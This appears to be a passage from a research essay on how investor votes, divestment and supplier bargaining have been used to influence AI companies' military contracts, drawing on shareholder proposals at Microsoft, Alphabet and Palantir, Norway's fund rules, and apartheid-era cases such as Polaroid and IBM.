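In *Tilting the wrong firms?*, Bams and van der Kroft (2026) looked for conditional investing in data on 9,130 companies in 77 countries. They scored companies' environmental and social promises, such as policies and targets, separately from their results, such as emissions and accidents. Investors who had signed the PRI bought more shares in companies whose promises improved, but did not respond to changes in results.

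Among companies that were starting to reform, higher ownership by these investors was associated with a cost of equity 27 basis points lower, more patents for climate technology and eventually better results. The pattern did not appear among companies that were already doing well or poor performers that had promised little. Conditional investing would produce these differences if it worked. But investors may have chosen companies that were about to improve. The 27 basis points is also about 60 times Berk and van Binsbergen's main estimate of the effect of divestment. Borrowing costs did not fall, which Bams and van der Kroft take as a sign that the investors' purchases lowered the cost of equity. However, a company's prospects could have improved in ways that shareholders valued and lenders did not.

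The evidence on escalation is also mostly observational. Mirova Research Center's *What makes shareholder engagement successful?*, a literature review from an asset manager's research arm, cites a 2025 study by Busch and colleagues of companies that received shareholder proposals. These companies improved their ESG performance and carbon intensity relative to similar companies, especially after repeated proposals. But investors probably file repeatedly on issues that matter to many people, and that wider concern could itself push a company to act. Heeb and Kölbel cite work by Becht and colleagues on combining engagement with screening. Its results point in the same direction as Heeb and Kölbel's experiment, but there too investors chose which companies to target.

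Researchers have much less evidence about selling after talks have failed. Investors whom Mirova Research Center consulted described selling as a last resort. One said that large simultaneous exits are rare, partly because rules on "acting in concert" restrict shareholders from planning them together. The review lists comparing voice with a credible threat of exit as one of the questions that researchers have yet to model. A fair test would have to compare investors who can sell with investors who can't, when both make the same request of similar companies.

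### What makes a threat credible?

The models and the available data suggest that a threat to leave is credible when those making it can bear the loss, their departure would hurt the target, their demand is clear, and they would return if the target complied. No study has tested all four conditions together.

The first condition comes mainly from theory. A fund that must hold every company in an index cannot threaten to sell one of them, however large its stake. Other investors can sell but would regret it, and managers may guess this. An investor can make it harder to back down by committing in advance. Edmans and colleagues note that a fund that broke its stated investment policy could lose clients or face its regulator. The index provider went further by publishing rules that removed companies automatically.

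Whether leaving would hurt the target depends on how easily it could replace what it lost, as it did when banks stopped lending to coal companies. The index experiment is a partial exception, since companies responded to a threat with very little money behind it. They probably did so because the request required so little of them. A company asked to give up a profitable contract would have more reason to work out how much the threat could hurt it.

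The experiment provides direct evidence that clear demands help. The exclusion rules were already public, yet companies became more likely to comply after someone explained them. A promise to sell in December unless a developer bars its models from selecting targets without human approval is clearer than an objection to "irresponsible military AI", which leaves the developer to guess what would satisfy the investor. The developer can estimate the cost of meeting the specific demand, and outsiders can at least partly check whether it has done so.

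Investors may find the promise to return hardest to keep. Broccardo and colleagues point out that once companies have reformed, the investors who pressed them will be tempted to sell the clean shares and buy more profitable dirty ones. Large institutions that publish their holdings, such as Norway's sovereign wealth fund, are easier to hold to that promise than private individuals. In practice, investors do not seem to have rewarded reform reliably, since neither the sustainable funds that Hartzmark and Shue studied nor the investors in Bams and van der Kroft's data responded much to real improvements.

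## What has investor pressure achieved at AI companies over military customers?

Shareholders of Microsoft, Alphabet and Palantir have voted on proposals about how governments, including armed forces, use the companies' products. All the proposals failed. They asked only for reports or assessments, so a company could have complied fully and kept every military customer. Some investors have sold their shares instead, mostly in Palantir. Norway's sovereign wealth fund has lost the power to exclude companies on ethical grounds.

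### Microsoft

In December 2022, Microsoft's shareholders voted on a proposal for an independent report on whether government customers' use of its technology, including under defence contracts, could contribute to violations of privacy and human rights. PRI's *Defense Customer Use of Microsoft Technology* records 20.43% support for the proposal. Its filers were particularly concerned about a $21 billion US Army contract for augmented-reality headsets. A second proposal about military sales received about 11%, according to GeekWire. The board opposed both, saying it had decided on principle not to withhold technology from institutions that people in democracies had elected. Microsoft was then one of four companies sharing a $9 billion contract to upgrade the US military's cloud computing.

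In December 2025, a group of shareholders asked Microsoft to assess how well it prevents customers from using its AI and cloud products to violate human rights or humanitarian law. The proposal received 26.34% support, with 1.34 billion votes for and 3.74 billion against (Microsoft, 2025). Another proposal, about data centres in Saudi Arabia and other countries with poor human rights records, received 27.48%.

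Support for the 2025 proposal was about six percentage points higher than for the 2022 one, but the two were worded differently, and the 2025 vote followed a summer of protests over the Israeli military's use of Microsoft's technology. Institutional Shareholder Services, a firm that advises large investors on how to vote, also backed the 2025 proposal. GeekWire called that backing rare for a first-time filing. The firm's main rival, Glass Lewis, advised voting against the proposal.

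A quarter of the vote is a respectable but unexceptional result. Shareholder proposals on all subjects averaged 27.9% support in 2026 (Randall, *Shareholder support rebounds even as proxy proposals hit new low*, 2026), but that average includes governance proposals, which are usually more popular. AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta averaged only 7.6% (Glass Lewis, *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals*, 2026), partly because founders control most of the votes at two of those companies.

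The 2025 proposal would have passed if shareholders had switched about 1.2 billion votes from against to for. The index fund managers BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street together own about a fifth of the average large American company. If they own as much of Microsoft and all opposed the proposal, they could have reversed the result by themselves. A campaign at Microsoft may therefore depend on persuading a few people at these firms, which rarely support such proposals.

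Few supporters of the human rights proposal tried to punish the board. Every director won at least 91.5% of the vote. The least popular had 438 million votes against, about a third of the number cast for the proposal, so at least two-thirds of the proposal's supporters did not vote against any given director. By contrast, the New York pension funds' campaign, which preceded a fall in pollution, threatened directors' seats.

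The clearest change in Microsoft's conduct came more than two months before the vote, so the vote cannot have caused it. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off an Israeli military intelligence unit's access to some services, after a newspaper reported that the unit was using them to surveil Palestinian civilians. Investors may still have added to the pressure.

In June 2026, Microsoft published a summary of its review of the Israeli case. Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026), a statement supporting a new proposal, criticises the summary for not explaining how Microsoft had investigated or whether the surveillance data had helped the military choose targets, and criticises the lack of deadlines for the steps Microsoft promised. The filers want more disclosure, so they have a reason to stress what is missing, but readers can check these specific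 complaints against the summary. Microsoft had promised to publish the findings, so it might have done so regardless of the vote.

On 8 December 2026, shareholders will vote on the new proposal, which again asks Microsoft to report on how well it detects misuse by customers, including military ones. Its 56 filers own more than $300 million of Microsoft shares, which is nearly four times what the previous year's filers held but still only about 0.01% of the company.

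### Alphabet

Investors in Alphabet, Google's parent company, face a harder task because its founders control most of the votes. In June 2026, shareholders voted on Proposal 11, a request for a report on whether gaps in Alphabet's oversight of customer data could lead to governments using its products for surveillance, censorship or targeting. The proposal cited Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion cloud contract with the Israeli government.

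More than 40 investors backed the proposal, according to *World's largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight* (Nolan, 2026). They wanted to know whether Google can see what governments do with its technology, and whether it would step in if it found misuse. They were also worried that in 2025 Google had dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons, and that it had recently made a deal with the Pentagon. The group managed $1.15 trillion but directly held only about $2.2 billion of Alphabet shares, or 0.05% of the company. Assets under management are a poor guide to an investor's power over one company, because most of the money is invested elsewhere.

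The proposal received 6.0% of the vote. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis based on totals from the company's Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) filing, estimates how shareholders other than insiders voted. Alphabet's Class A shares carry one vote each, its Class B shares carry ten, and its Class C shares carry none. Insiders own nearly all of the 836 million Class B shares, which are 6.9% of all shares but have 58.9% of the voting power.

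The official result is:

744 million votes for ÷ 12,370 million votes cast = 6.0%

If every Class B share voted against the proposal, removing their votes gives:

744 million ÷ (12,370 million − 8,358 million) = 18.5%

Alphabet does not publish results by class, so this is an estimate. It is probably close to the upper limit, because support among other shareholders was lower if any Class B holders did not vote or voted for the proposal. Excluding the insiders' votes raises the share in favor, but more than four-fifths of the remaining votes were still against the proposal.

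The same arithmetic shows that outside shareholders cannot win. They cast about 4,012 million votes, or 32% of the total, so even a unanimous outside vote would have lost by more than two to one. A proposal to give every share one vote won an estimated 96% of their votes but failed with 31% of the total.

Insiders' votes also make it harder to bring a proposal back. Under Rule 14a-8, the SEC's rule on shareholder proposals, a company can refuse to put a proposal to a vote again the next year if the proposal won less than 5% the first time. At Alphabet, a proposal needs about 15% of the outside vote to reach 5% overall. Proposal 11 reached that threshold, but a proposal to make the board's audit committee responsible for overseeing AI received 3.7% of all votes, or an estimated 11.5% of the outside vote.

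*Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting*, written nearly three months after the event, credited only one of the ten shareholder proposals, the one about the audit committee, with any influence on the company. Alphabet had created a risk committee before the vote and then cited it as a reason to reject the proposal. The board made a similar argument against Proposal 11, saying that existing privacy safeguards and disclosures were enough.

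### Palantir

Palantir, which sells data analysis software to armed forces and immigration authorities, is an even harder target because the work its critics dislike is central to its business. In June 2026, its shareholders voted on Proposal 5, in which a congregation of Catholic sisters asked for a report on the human rights effects of the company's products. The sisters were mainly worried about immigration enforcement. The Presbyterian Church had filed a separate proposal about products for defence customers.

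The sisters' proposal officially received 13% of the vote. The filers announced in Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Sisters of St. Joseph of Peace Urge Palantir to Conduct Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2026) that 56% of votes from outside the company had supported it, but that figure does not fit the voting rules in Palantir's *Proxy Statement* (2026). If the figure were right, most of Palantir's ordinary investors would have voted against management on human rights.

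Palantir's three founders hold Class F shares, which carry a variable number of votes. When the founders' ordinary shares fall short, the Class F shares raise their total to just under 50% of the votes at a shareholder meeting. In April 2026, the ordinary shares of the founders and their affiliates carried about 1,016 million votes. If other shareholders cast 1,200 million votes, the Class F shares would carry about 184 million, making the two sides almost equal.

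The founders' group should therefore have cast about half of the votes. If all of those votes opposed the proposal, its 13% support amounts to about 26% of the votes cast by other shareholders. That share could reach 56% only if insiders had cast about 77% of all the votes. Employees and others hold some Class B shares, which carry ten votes each, but their shares have only about 61 million votes in total, too few to explain the difference.

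Stock options are a likely explanation. The filers took insiders' holdings from a table in the proxy statement, and such tables normally include shares that executives could soon acquire by exercising options. By the end of 2025, the chief executive, Alexander Karp, could exercise options on 63 million Class B shares, which would carry about 634 million votes. Unexercised options have no votes, so subtracting them from the votes against the proposal would make outside support look much higher than it was.

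| Vote | What filers asked for | Official support | Estimated support without insiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2022 | Report on government and defence customers' use of technology | 20.4% | About the same |
| Microsoft, 2022 | Second review of military sales | About 11% | About the same |
| Microsoft, 2025 | Assessment of checks on misuse by customers | 26.3% | About the same |
| Alphabet, 2026 | Report on customer data and government misuse | 6.0% | 18.5% |
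| Palantir, 2026 | Human rights impact assessment | 13% | About 26% (filers claim 56%) |

On these estimates, the three most recent proposals won between 18% and 27% of outside votes. That is a large minority, but all three would have failed even without special founder shares.

Palantir's board had argued that the assessment would provide no "materially useful information" and cited its duty to keep customers' information confidential. Large investors had already sent the board requests. In February, the New York City Comptroller's *Letter to Palantir Technologies Requesting Third-Party Human Rights Risk Assessment* (2026) asked for an independent assessment of Palantir's work for immigration authorities. In May, 34 investors managing $336 billion wrote to the board about its lack of transparency.

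Norway's sovereign wealth fund voted for both human rights proposals at Palantir. But *Vår stemmegivning*, Norges Bank Investment Management's voting record, shows that the fund also voted for every director, including the founders, and for executives' pay. Voting against the founders would have shown that the fund held them responsible, though it would not have removed them. The fund also said it would not support a proposal that "appears to impose a strategy" on a company. It might therefore oppose a proposal to stop selling AI for targeting, even though it supports requests for information about such sales.

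### Norway stops excluding companies

The Norwegian fund, worth about $2.1 trillion, used to have a formal way to escalate its demands. Its manager, Norges Bank Investment Management, talks to companies and votes its shares. A separate Council on Ethics, established in 2004, checked companies against guidelines set by the Ministry of Finance. It could recommend that the fund keep its shares while the council watched for improvement (observation) or sell them (exclusion). Norges Bank, the central bank, made the final decision. At the end of 2024, the fund was excluding 104 companies on the council's advice, according to Chief Investment Officer's *Norway Pension Giant’s ‘Ethical’ Investment Policy Placed on Hold by Parliament*.

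This system had several features that make a threat to divest credible. The rules were public, an independent body investigated the facts, and a company under observation knew it could be excluded next. The fund could also readmit a company if its conduct improved.

In November 2025, Norway's parliament voted by 85 to 17 to change the guidelines. Bloomberg's *Norway Lawmakers Back Raising the Bar for Oil Fund Divestments* (2025) reported that lawmakers wanted to reduce the risk that the fund would have to sell shares in the largest technology companies. The finance minister, Jens Stoltenberg, said the council had been planning to examine Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet, which worked for the Israeli government. He also said the United States had publicly raised concerns after the fund sold its shares in Caterpillar, whose bulldozers Israel had used in the Palestinian territories, according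 to The Irish Times' *Norway suspends $2.1tn oil fund’s ethics rules to avoid selling Big Tech* (2025).

Cecilie Hellestveit resigned from the council in protest. In Bloomberg's *Norway Big Tech Holdings Weren’t at Risk, Ex-Ethics Adviser Says* (2025), she said the fund had never been at risk of having to sell its technology shares and that the government's fear "had no root in reality". Both accounts could be partly true. The council might have examined the companies without recommending exclusion, and Norges Bank could have rejected a recommendation. But the government evidently thought the risk was serious enough to suspend a two-decade-old system.

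The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *The Norwegian Pension Fund Hits Pause on Responsible Investing* objects that the decision shows companies they can avoid divestment by being large enough. The objection is a good one, because a fund that tries to invest across the whole market can exclude a small weapons maker with little effect on its returns, but excluding Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet would change them noticeably. The largest AI suppliers are therefore among the companies that such a fund would find hardest to threaten with divestment.

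Under the interim rules, the council still monitors companies but can no longer recommend observation or exclusion. *The Council on Ethics*, from Norway's Ministry of Finance, explains that the council passes companies' names to Norges Bank, which can raise its concerns with them as a shareholder. According to the Council on Ethics' *The Council’s activities, 2015–2025*, the council does not publish its assessments of these companies, but it still publishes any advice to lift an existing exclusion. A technology company that the council criticises therefore avoids the threat of exclusion and much of the bad publicity.

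The Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *The Government Follows Up on the Parliament’s Decision Regarding the Ethical Framework* (2025) announced a committee to review the guidelines, and the government gave it until 15 October 2026 to report. The remaining steps, according to the Norwegian government's *UN Working Group on the issue of human rights and transnational corporations*, are a public consultation and then a government proposal to parliament. The interim rules apply until a new framework replaces them.

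Since the change, the fund has continued to use its votes, supporting Alphabet's Proposal 11 and the human rights proposals at Palantir. But it has given up the threat that might have made companies pay more attention to those votes.

### Funds that sold Palantir

Several European investors have sold Palantir shares or removed them from some of their funds. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Investor pressure on Palantir builds* lists the following cases:

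| Investor | Date | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Storebrand, Norway | 2024 | Sold its shares over sales to Israel for use in the occupied Palestinian territories |
| KBC and Degroof Petercam, Belgium | March 2026 | Reportedly removed Palantir from their sustainable funds |
| Argenta, Belgium | March 2026 | Reportedly removed Palantir from all its funds |
| ABP, Netherlands | April 2026 | Sold its shares, saying that it weighs risk, cost and sustainability |
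| Cardano | First quarter of 2026 | Sold 5.9 million shares, 89% of its holding, in connection with a change to its sustainability categories |

Few of these investors gave Palantir a clear condition for their return. ABP's explanation was so general that it could apply to almost any investment decision. Storebrand identified the sales it objected to, so Palantir could work out what it would have to give up to win Storebrand back.

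The sales were also small relative to Palantir. Cardano's 5.9 million shares, a large holding for one manager, were worth around $840 million at the price in early June. That was about 0.25% of the company, which was then worth about $340 billion. Other investors bought the shares, and research on divestment gives little reason to expect a sale of this size to raise Palantir's cost of capital noticeably.

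The defeat of the shareholder proposals does not convincingly explain the 5.76% fall in Palantir's shares on the day of its annual meeting, although one industry report that the centre quotes linked the two. The founders had nearly half the votes and the board opposed the proposals, so investors should have expected them to fail, and an expected defeat should hardly move the price. A volatile technology share can fall by 6% in a day for many other reasons.

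The sales may have had more effect on Palantir's reputation. The centre also reports that clients in New York decided not to renew contracts because of reputational risk. Losing contracts could cost Palantir revenue, which share sales do not. But campaigners had criticised the company for years before most of these funds sold, so the same criticism could have caused both the sales and the lost contracts. Meanwhile, the Pentagon made Palantir's Maven targeting system a core military programme. None of the sales seems to have persuaded Palantir to give up or restrict a military contract.

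### Rule 14a-8

American investors may soon lose the easiest way to put these questions to a vote. Rule 14a-8 requires a listed company to include qualifying shareholder proposals, at its own expense, in the materials it sends to all shareholders before its annual meeting. To qualify, even a small investor needs only to have held at least $2,000 of shares for three years, $15,000 for two years or $25,000 for one.

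On 16 September 2026, the SEC proposed abolishing Rule 14a-8. *Rescission of Rule 14a-8’s Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals* (2026) argues that the rule exceeds the commission's legal authority and is bad policy. Under the proposal, state law and each company's governing documents would determine the role of shareholder proposals.

A shareholder might still be able to present a proposal at the meeting, but most investors vote in advance by giving management a proxy, which is permission to vote on their behalf. The SEC also wants to let management use these proxies more freely to vote on proposals missing from the company's materials. Shareholders could opt out, but many would probably keep the default. To win, an investor would need to contact other shareholders directly, which a religious order could seldom afford at a company the size of Microsoft.

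Attanayake (2026), in *SEC Move Would Make it Harder for Shareholders to Push Companies*, points out that companies can feel pressure to take nonbinding shareholder proposals seriously. Investors who now withdraw proposals in return for concessions would lose that leverage if companies could exclude them.

For the 2026 season, SEC staff stopped reviewing most company requests to exclude shareholder proposals. Amazon's record gives some idea of what might follow. In 2025, Amazon tried to exclude 12 proposals. The staff agreed in five cases, the filers withdrew three proposals, and four went to a vote. In 2026, Amazon tried to exclude seven, and none reached a vote. This is only one company, and some of the seven may have been weak proposals. Alphabet tried to exclude only one proposal in 2026 and Meta none, so the effect probably depends on how eager a company is to avoid a vote.

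Some conservative activists also want to keep the rule. The National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative group that has filed proposals about AI companies' use of data, asked Procter & Gamble, Microsoft and Oracle to preserve shareholders' existing rights (Mr. CorpGov, 2026, *Shareholder Proposals Concerning... Shareholder Proposals*). Microsoft agreed to do so through 2027 (Holloway, 2026, *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027*). Its agreement supports the SEC's view that companies can set suitable rules for themselves. But the companies most willing to make such promises are probably those least likely to exclude proposals, and a founder-controlled company has less reason to agree.

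The SEC allowed 60 days for public comment, starting when the proposal appeared in the Federal Register. The existing rule stays in force unless the commission adopts a final version.

### Anthropic after its flotation

Before November 2026, Anthropic's founders, employees and private backers such as Amazon and Google owned most of its shares. Now the public can buy them, including the pension funds and religious investors that have pressed Microsoft and Palantir. Index funds will probably become large owners too.

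Someone who bought $25,000 of shares in the flotation, about 300 at the offer price, would have to wait until November 2027 to meet the one-year requirement for filing a shareholder proposal. The first vote on such a proposal would probably come in 2028, and only if Rule 14a-8 or an equivalent company policy still exists.

Public shareholders may also have little power over the board. In 2023, Anthropic announced a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, and said the trust would eventually choose a majority of its directors. As long as the trust has that power, investors who object to Anthropic's military policy cannot replace most of the board, even with nearly every public shareholder's vote. They would also have to persuade the trustees, which might be easier than persuading a founder with billions of dollars in shares, because the trustees would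 not lose money if Anthropic turned down a contract.

The trustees could also resist shareholders who want Anthropic to supply more to the military. Investors who care mainly about returns may press Anthropic to accept the Pentagon's terms, in the hope of ending the company's designation as a supply-chain risk.

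## Which findings about investors carry over to companies that supply militaries?

Investors' success rates are a poor guide to an AI developer's chances of influencing a military, and estimates of how divestment affects the cost of capital don't apply, because militaries don't sell shares. Two other findings may carry over better. Refusing to lend worked best against companies that could not easily replace the loans, and specific demands seemed to work better than vague ones. Neither pattern is unique to finance, but a developer's position differs from an investor's in important ways.

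### How a supplier differs from a shareholder

The last column of this table shows which course each difference favours for the developer. Staying means supplying the military while negotiating over how it uses the model.

| | Investor and company | AI developer and military | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of substitutes | Thousands of other investors | A handful of developers with comparable models | Withholding, until rivals catch up |
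| Cost of replacement | Almost nothing for a listed share | Testing, integration and security clearance | Withholding |
| Formal rights | A vote, which the investor loses by selling | Only what the contract contains | Withholding before signing; staying afterwards if the terms are good |
| Visibility of conduct | Published accounts and pollution data | Mostly secret | Staying if the developer can see how the military uses the model; otherwise withholding |
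| How central the disputed conduct is | Often marginal, such as one plant's emissions | Often central, such as choosing targets | Withholding for central uses; staying for marginal ones |
| Target's power to retaliate | Slight | Blacklisting, or an order to supply | Staying |

A military can have very few substitutes for a supplier. In February 2026, Anthropic was one of only two AI providers authorised for classified work at the Pentagon, according to Reason (2026). No shareholder in Microsoft is that hard to replace. But the military decides which providers to authorise, so it can create substitutes in a way that a company short of investors cannot.

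Shareholders and suppliers have different formal rights, and this matters mainly for timing. Shareholders keep their votes even if they annoy management, but a supplier has only the rights in its contract with the military, so its best chance of getting a restriction is before it signs. A restriction in the contract binds the customer, which is more than most shareholders ever get, since most shareholder proposals are non-binding.

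Investors have had the least success with requests that threatened a company's main business. By analogy, a developer will probably find it harder to persuade a military not to use its model in combat than not to use it for domestic surveillance, which is not most armed forces' main work. If negotiations over a military's main work are likely to fail anyway, a developer gives up little influence by refusing to supply its model for that work.

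### How much can a supplier demand?

Suppose the best supplier's model is worth 100 to a military over the life of a contract, after subtracting its price. The next best is worth 85, and switching to it would cost 10, leaving the military with 75. The military should therefore accept restrictions that reduce the best model's value by up to 25 rather than lose that supplier.

If the rival's model improves to 95 and switching becomes free, the limit falls to 5, and the best supplier loses most of its leverage even though its model is as good as before.

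If every rival makes the same demand, the military can avoid the restriction only by doing without such models. If its older software is worth 40, it should accept restrictions that reduce the model's value by up to 60. A single rival that instead offers an unrestricted model worth 80, with the same switching cost of 10, lowers that limit to 30.

| Situation | What the military has if it rejects the restriction | Costliest restriction it should accept |
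|---|---|---|
| Rival worth 85, switching costs 10 | 75 | 25 |
| Rival worth 95, switching is free | 95 | 5 |
| All suppliers make the same demand | 40 | 60 |
| One weaker supplier holds out | 70 | 30 |

These figures are upper limits, and a military may have good reasons to reject a restriction that would burden it much less. If it loses 10 by conceding a term to one supplier, and three others then win similar terms in their own contracts, it loses 40 in total. A general rule against such terms helps officials resist the first request. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to use only models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", as Reason reported.

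A restriction can disadvantage the military even if it has no plans for the forbidden use. The Internet Governance Project's *What Everyone Is Missing About Anthropic and the Pentagon* (2026) explains that the Pentagon wants flexibility because it cannot predict future combat. If a forbidden use has a one-in-ten chance of one day being worth 100 to the military, accepting the restriction means losing an expected value of 10 today.

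So far the supplier loses only the contract by leaving. Suppose the contract brings it a profit of 10, but supplying the model without restrictions would make it 15 worse off through resignations, lost customers and its own objections to the use. Unrestricted supply is then worth −5 to the supplier and leaving is worth 0, so its threat to leave is credible. If the government imposes a penalty of 8 for leaving, leaving is worth −8 and the supplier would do better to give in. Officials who know this need not concede anything, even though losing the supplier would still leave the military 25 worse off.

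The supplier can make its threat to leave credible again by ensuring that it would lose more by giving in. If it has publicly promised its staff and customers that it will never allow the use, it might lose 25 by giving in instead of 15. Unrestricted supply is then worth −15 to the supplier, so leaving is again the better choice. The penalty for leaving may also hurt the government. If it forces military contractors to stop using the supplier's model, and this reduces the military's payoff by a further 10, a breakdown leaves the military with 65. The military should then be willing to accept restrictions that make it worse off by up to 35 to avoid a breakdown.

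A government may also be able to compel a company to supply it, which removes the option of leaving. In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon threatened to designate the company a supply-chain risk and to invoke the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that could give it broader authority over the company's products. According to DW, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the threats "inherently contradictory" because they implied that the same models were both a security risk and essential to national security.

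South Africa's apartheid government used compulsion too. *An Exercise in the Art of the Possible* (Webb, 2023) describes a 1983 letter about an order requiring Standard Oil of California to sell to the South African police and military. Investors' experience is no guide here, because no company can order an investor to keep its shares.

### Polaroid stays, then leaves

Foreign companies in apartheid South Africa provide a better historical test than the share boycott, because they sold products that the state itself used.

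Polaroid made instant cameras and film. In 1970, two Black employees at its Massachusetts headquarters, Caroline Hunter and Ken Williams, discovered that South Africa was using the company's products for passbooks, the documents that controlled where Black people could live and work. They founded the Polaroid Revolutionary Workers Movement, which demanded that Polaroid leave South Africa, publicly state its position on apartheid and give its South African profits to liberation movements, according to Facing History & Ourselves' *What Is Ethical?* That October, two weeks after a protest by more than 200 people, most of them employees, Polaroid announced that it would stop sales that might serve apartheid, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Polaroid Stops Selling Its Film Products To South Africa* (1970).

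In January 1971, after sending four employees to investigate, Polaroid decided to stay in South Africa, with conditions. Its distributor there, Frank & Hirsch, would stop selling to the government but keep supplying private customers. Polaroid also promised higher pay and better training for the distributor's non-white staff, and money for Black education. It fired Hunter and Williams.

Polaroid therefore stayed in South Africa but withheld its products from the state. How much the state needed them is uncertain. In *Polaroid in Südafrika*, Jelonnek (2019) reports that ten employees defending the company said 65 of its ID-2 identity-card machines had gone to South Africa, 13 of them to the military. They denied that anyone had used the machines for passbooks but said that about 10% of passbook photographs were on Polaroid film. Jelonnek could not find a passbook in the ID-2 format, so the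 most serious charge, that the machines were used for passbooks, remains unproven. If the 10% figure is right, the state already used other film for about 90% of passbook photographs and could probably have replaced Polaroid's without much trouble.

The restriction also depended on a distributor with a reason to break it. A Polaroid vice-president admitted to Congress in 1971 that film for existing machines might reach the government indirectly. African Activist Archive's *Polaroid Revolutionary Workers Movement* reports that in 1977 it became public that the distributor, Frank & Hirsch, had been selling the government film for passbooks. Polaroid cut off all business with South Africa on 21 November. GBH, a Boston broadcaster, reports that a newspaper article prompted the withdrawal and that managers denied knowing about the sales.

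Polaroid took almost seven years to learn that its restriction on film sales had failed, and film is easier to trace than software. A developer whose model reaches a military through a cloud company or a defence contractor has the same problem, and secrecy makes it worse. Unless the developer can inspect how the customer uses the model, it may not learn that a restriction has failed until a journalist reports it.

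Polaroid's departure does not seem to have weakened the pass laws, which lasted until 1986. *The World Is Watching* (2006), a history of the episode, concludes that Polaroid's engagement "proved futile". But it also argues that the company's example led other American firms to question their presence in South Africa and inspired student divestment campaigns and Leon Sullivan's later code of conduct. If so, the workers' protest affected other companies more than it affected the South African state.

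### IBM sells its subsidiary

IBM's computers were more useful to the apartheid state than Polaroid's film. Two of them ran a population registry with details of seven million people, according to Multinational Monitor (1982). In a leaflet described by African Activist Archive, IBM workers who opposed the business said that at least a third of IBM's South African sales were to the government.

IBM alone could not have denied computers to the South African state. The British company ICL had 588 of the estimated 1,436 systems in South Africa and Namibia at the end of 1977 (about 41%), according to Anti-Apartheid Movement (1978). ICL's local managing director said it had decided to support South Africa's "business, government and the people". A joint refusal might have been far more powerful, because American companies alone made 75% of computer sales there by 1980. This matches the difference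 in the bargaining example between a demand from one supplier and a demand from all of them.

Edwards and Hecht (2010) explain in *History and the Technopolitics of Identity* that activists and Western governments came to see dependence on foreign technology as one of South Africa's main weaknesses. Their campaigns led to international embargoes on computers and nuclear systems. But a determined state can sometimes become its own supplier. Although the United States had refused from the start to share its knowledge of reactors and atomic weapons, by 1970 South Africa had built a pilot plant for enriching uranium, using a process that closely resembled a German one. A military without access to the best commercial AI model could similarly adapt one whose weights anyone can download, probably in much less time than South Africa took to build its plant.

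In October 1986, IBM announced that it would leave South Africa. The Los Angeles Times' *IBM to End Its Presence in S. Africa* reported that IBM would sell its subsidiary to a new company, run by the same local manager, that would keep selling and servicing IBM machines. The business made up less than 1% of IBM's $50 billion in annual sales, so IBM could easily have afforded to stop supplying the country. By then, the US Commerce Department had banned American companies from selling computers to South Africa's military, police, prisons and other agencies that enforced apartheid. The law therefore restricted sales to the state more than IBM's withdrawal did.

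The new owner of IBM's South African business was a trust called Information Services Management, according to the Los Angeles Times' *IBM Pullout From S. Africa Completed* (1987). IBM gave the trust the exclusive right to sell IBM products in South Africa. The next year, church groups and other shareholders proposed that IBM stop supplying it, and IBM opposed the proposal (Los Angeles Times, 1988). IBM later bought a 24% stake in the successor company for $32.7 million, with an option to take control. Tech Monitor noted that this company was still the only supplier of IBM products in South Africa.

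IBM's departure changed who owned the business but did not stop the supply of its products, much as selling a polluting factory did not clean it up. An AI developer could repeat this, by mistake or as a deliberate trick, if it closed its defence division but licensed its models to a contractor that serves the same customers.

Courts did not make up for the companies' weak policies. In a lawsuit by South African victims of apartheid, the Second Circuit held in *Balintulo v. Ford Motor Co* (2015) that a company was not liable for aiding and abetting a government's crimes if it knew about them but did not have the purpose of helping commit them. That protection makes it harder for a supplier to tell a government that the supplier's lawyers insist on a restriction.

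### The Sullivan Principles

Leon Sullivan was a Baptist minister on the board of General Motors. At his first meeting, in 1971, he backed a shareholder proposal for the company to leave South Africa. The proposal won 1.29% of the vote. He gradually came to favour reform from within, and in March 1977 he published a code of conduct for American companies there. The Sullivan Principles called for desegregated workplaces, equal pay for equal work, training and promotion for Black staff, and help with housing, schools and health. Seidman (2003), in *Monitoring Multinationals*, reports that 112 of about 250 American companies in South Africa had signed the principles by 1985.

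Seidman argues that companies signed the code because institutional investors pressed them to. Following Harvard's lead in 1977, universities, pension funds and local governments agreed to keep shares only in companies that could show they were promoting reform, and they used the code to decide which ones qualified. Edmans and colleagues later modelled this kind of conditional exclusion. Studies at the time suggested that a company's grade under the code did not greatly affect its share price, yet many companies linked their South African managers' bonuses to that grade. Investors evidently influenced the companies, though probably not by making capital more expensive.

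The grades measured conduct badly. The consulting firm Arthur D. Little based them mostly on what companies reported about themselves. Spending on community projects was the only principle it graded entirely on verified data. Managers learned within five years that spending more was the surest way to a good grade, and by June 1985 the signatories had spent over $15 million on health, education, training and similar projects. Nobody measured whether the projects did any good. In 1982, 31 companies were in the top category, but in the preceding three years only nine American companies had signed recognition agreements with unions representing Black workers, according to Webb.

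At companies that signed the code, the share of supervisors who were Black, Coloured or Asian rose from 3% in 1977 to 16% in 1993. It is unclear how much of this increase the code caused, because South Africa began to let Black workers into skilled jobs in 1979, and Seidman had no comparison group of non-signatories. She found no evidence that the signatories narrowed the gap between Black and white workers' average wages.

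Workers sometimes got more from the code than its monitors did. Webb describes how a chemical workers' union used it against Colgate-Palmolive, which had a top grade under the code but refused to meet the union. The union's organiser wrote to Sullivan, using his own statements against the company. The company recognised the union in August 1981, after a boycott of its products and a vote to strike. The boycott and the strike threat probably mattered more than the letter, but the code gave the union a public promise to hold the company to. A developer's published usage restriction might help a legislator or a military lawyer in the same way.

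The code did much less to change the state. Even the stricter versions of the 1980s did not stop companies from paying taxes to the government or supplying its armed forces. The signatories agreed in 1978 that they could not transform South African society and would have serious problems if they tried. By 1985, the country's non-racial trade union movement supported full withdrawal, although it expected its members to lose jobs.

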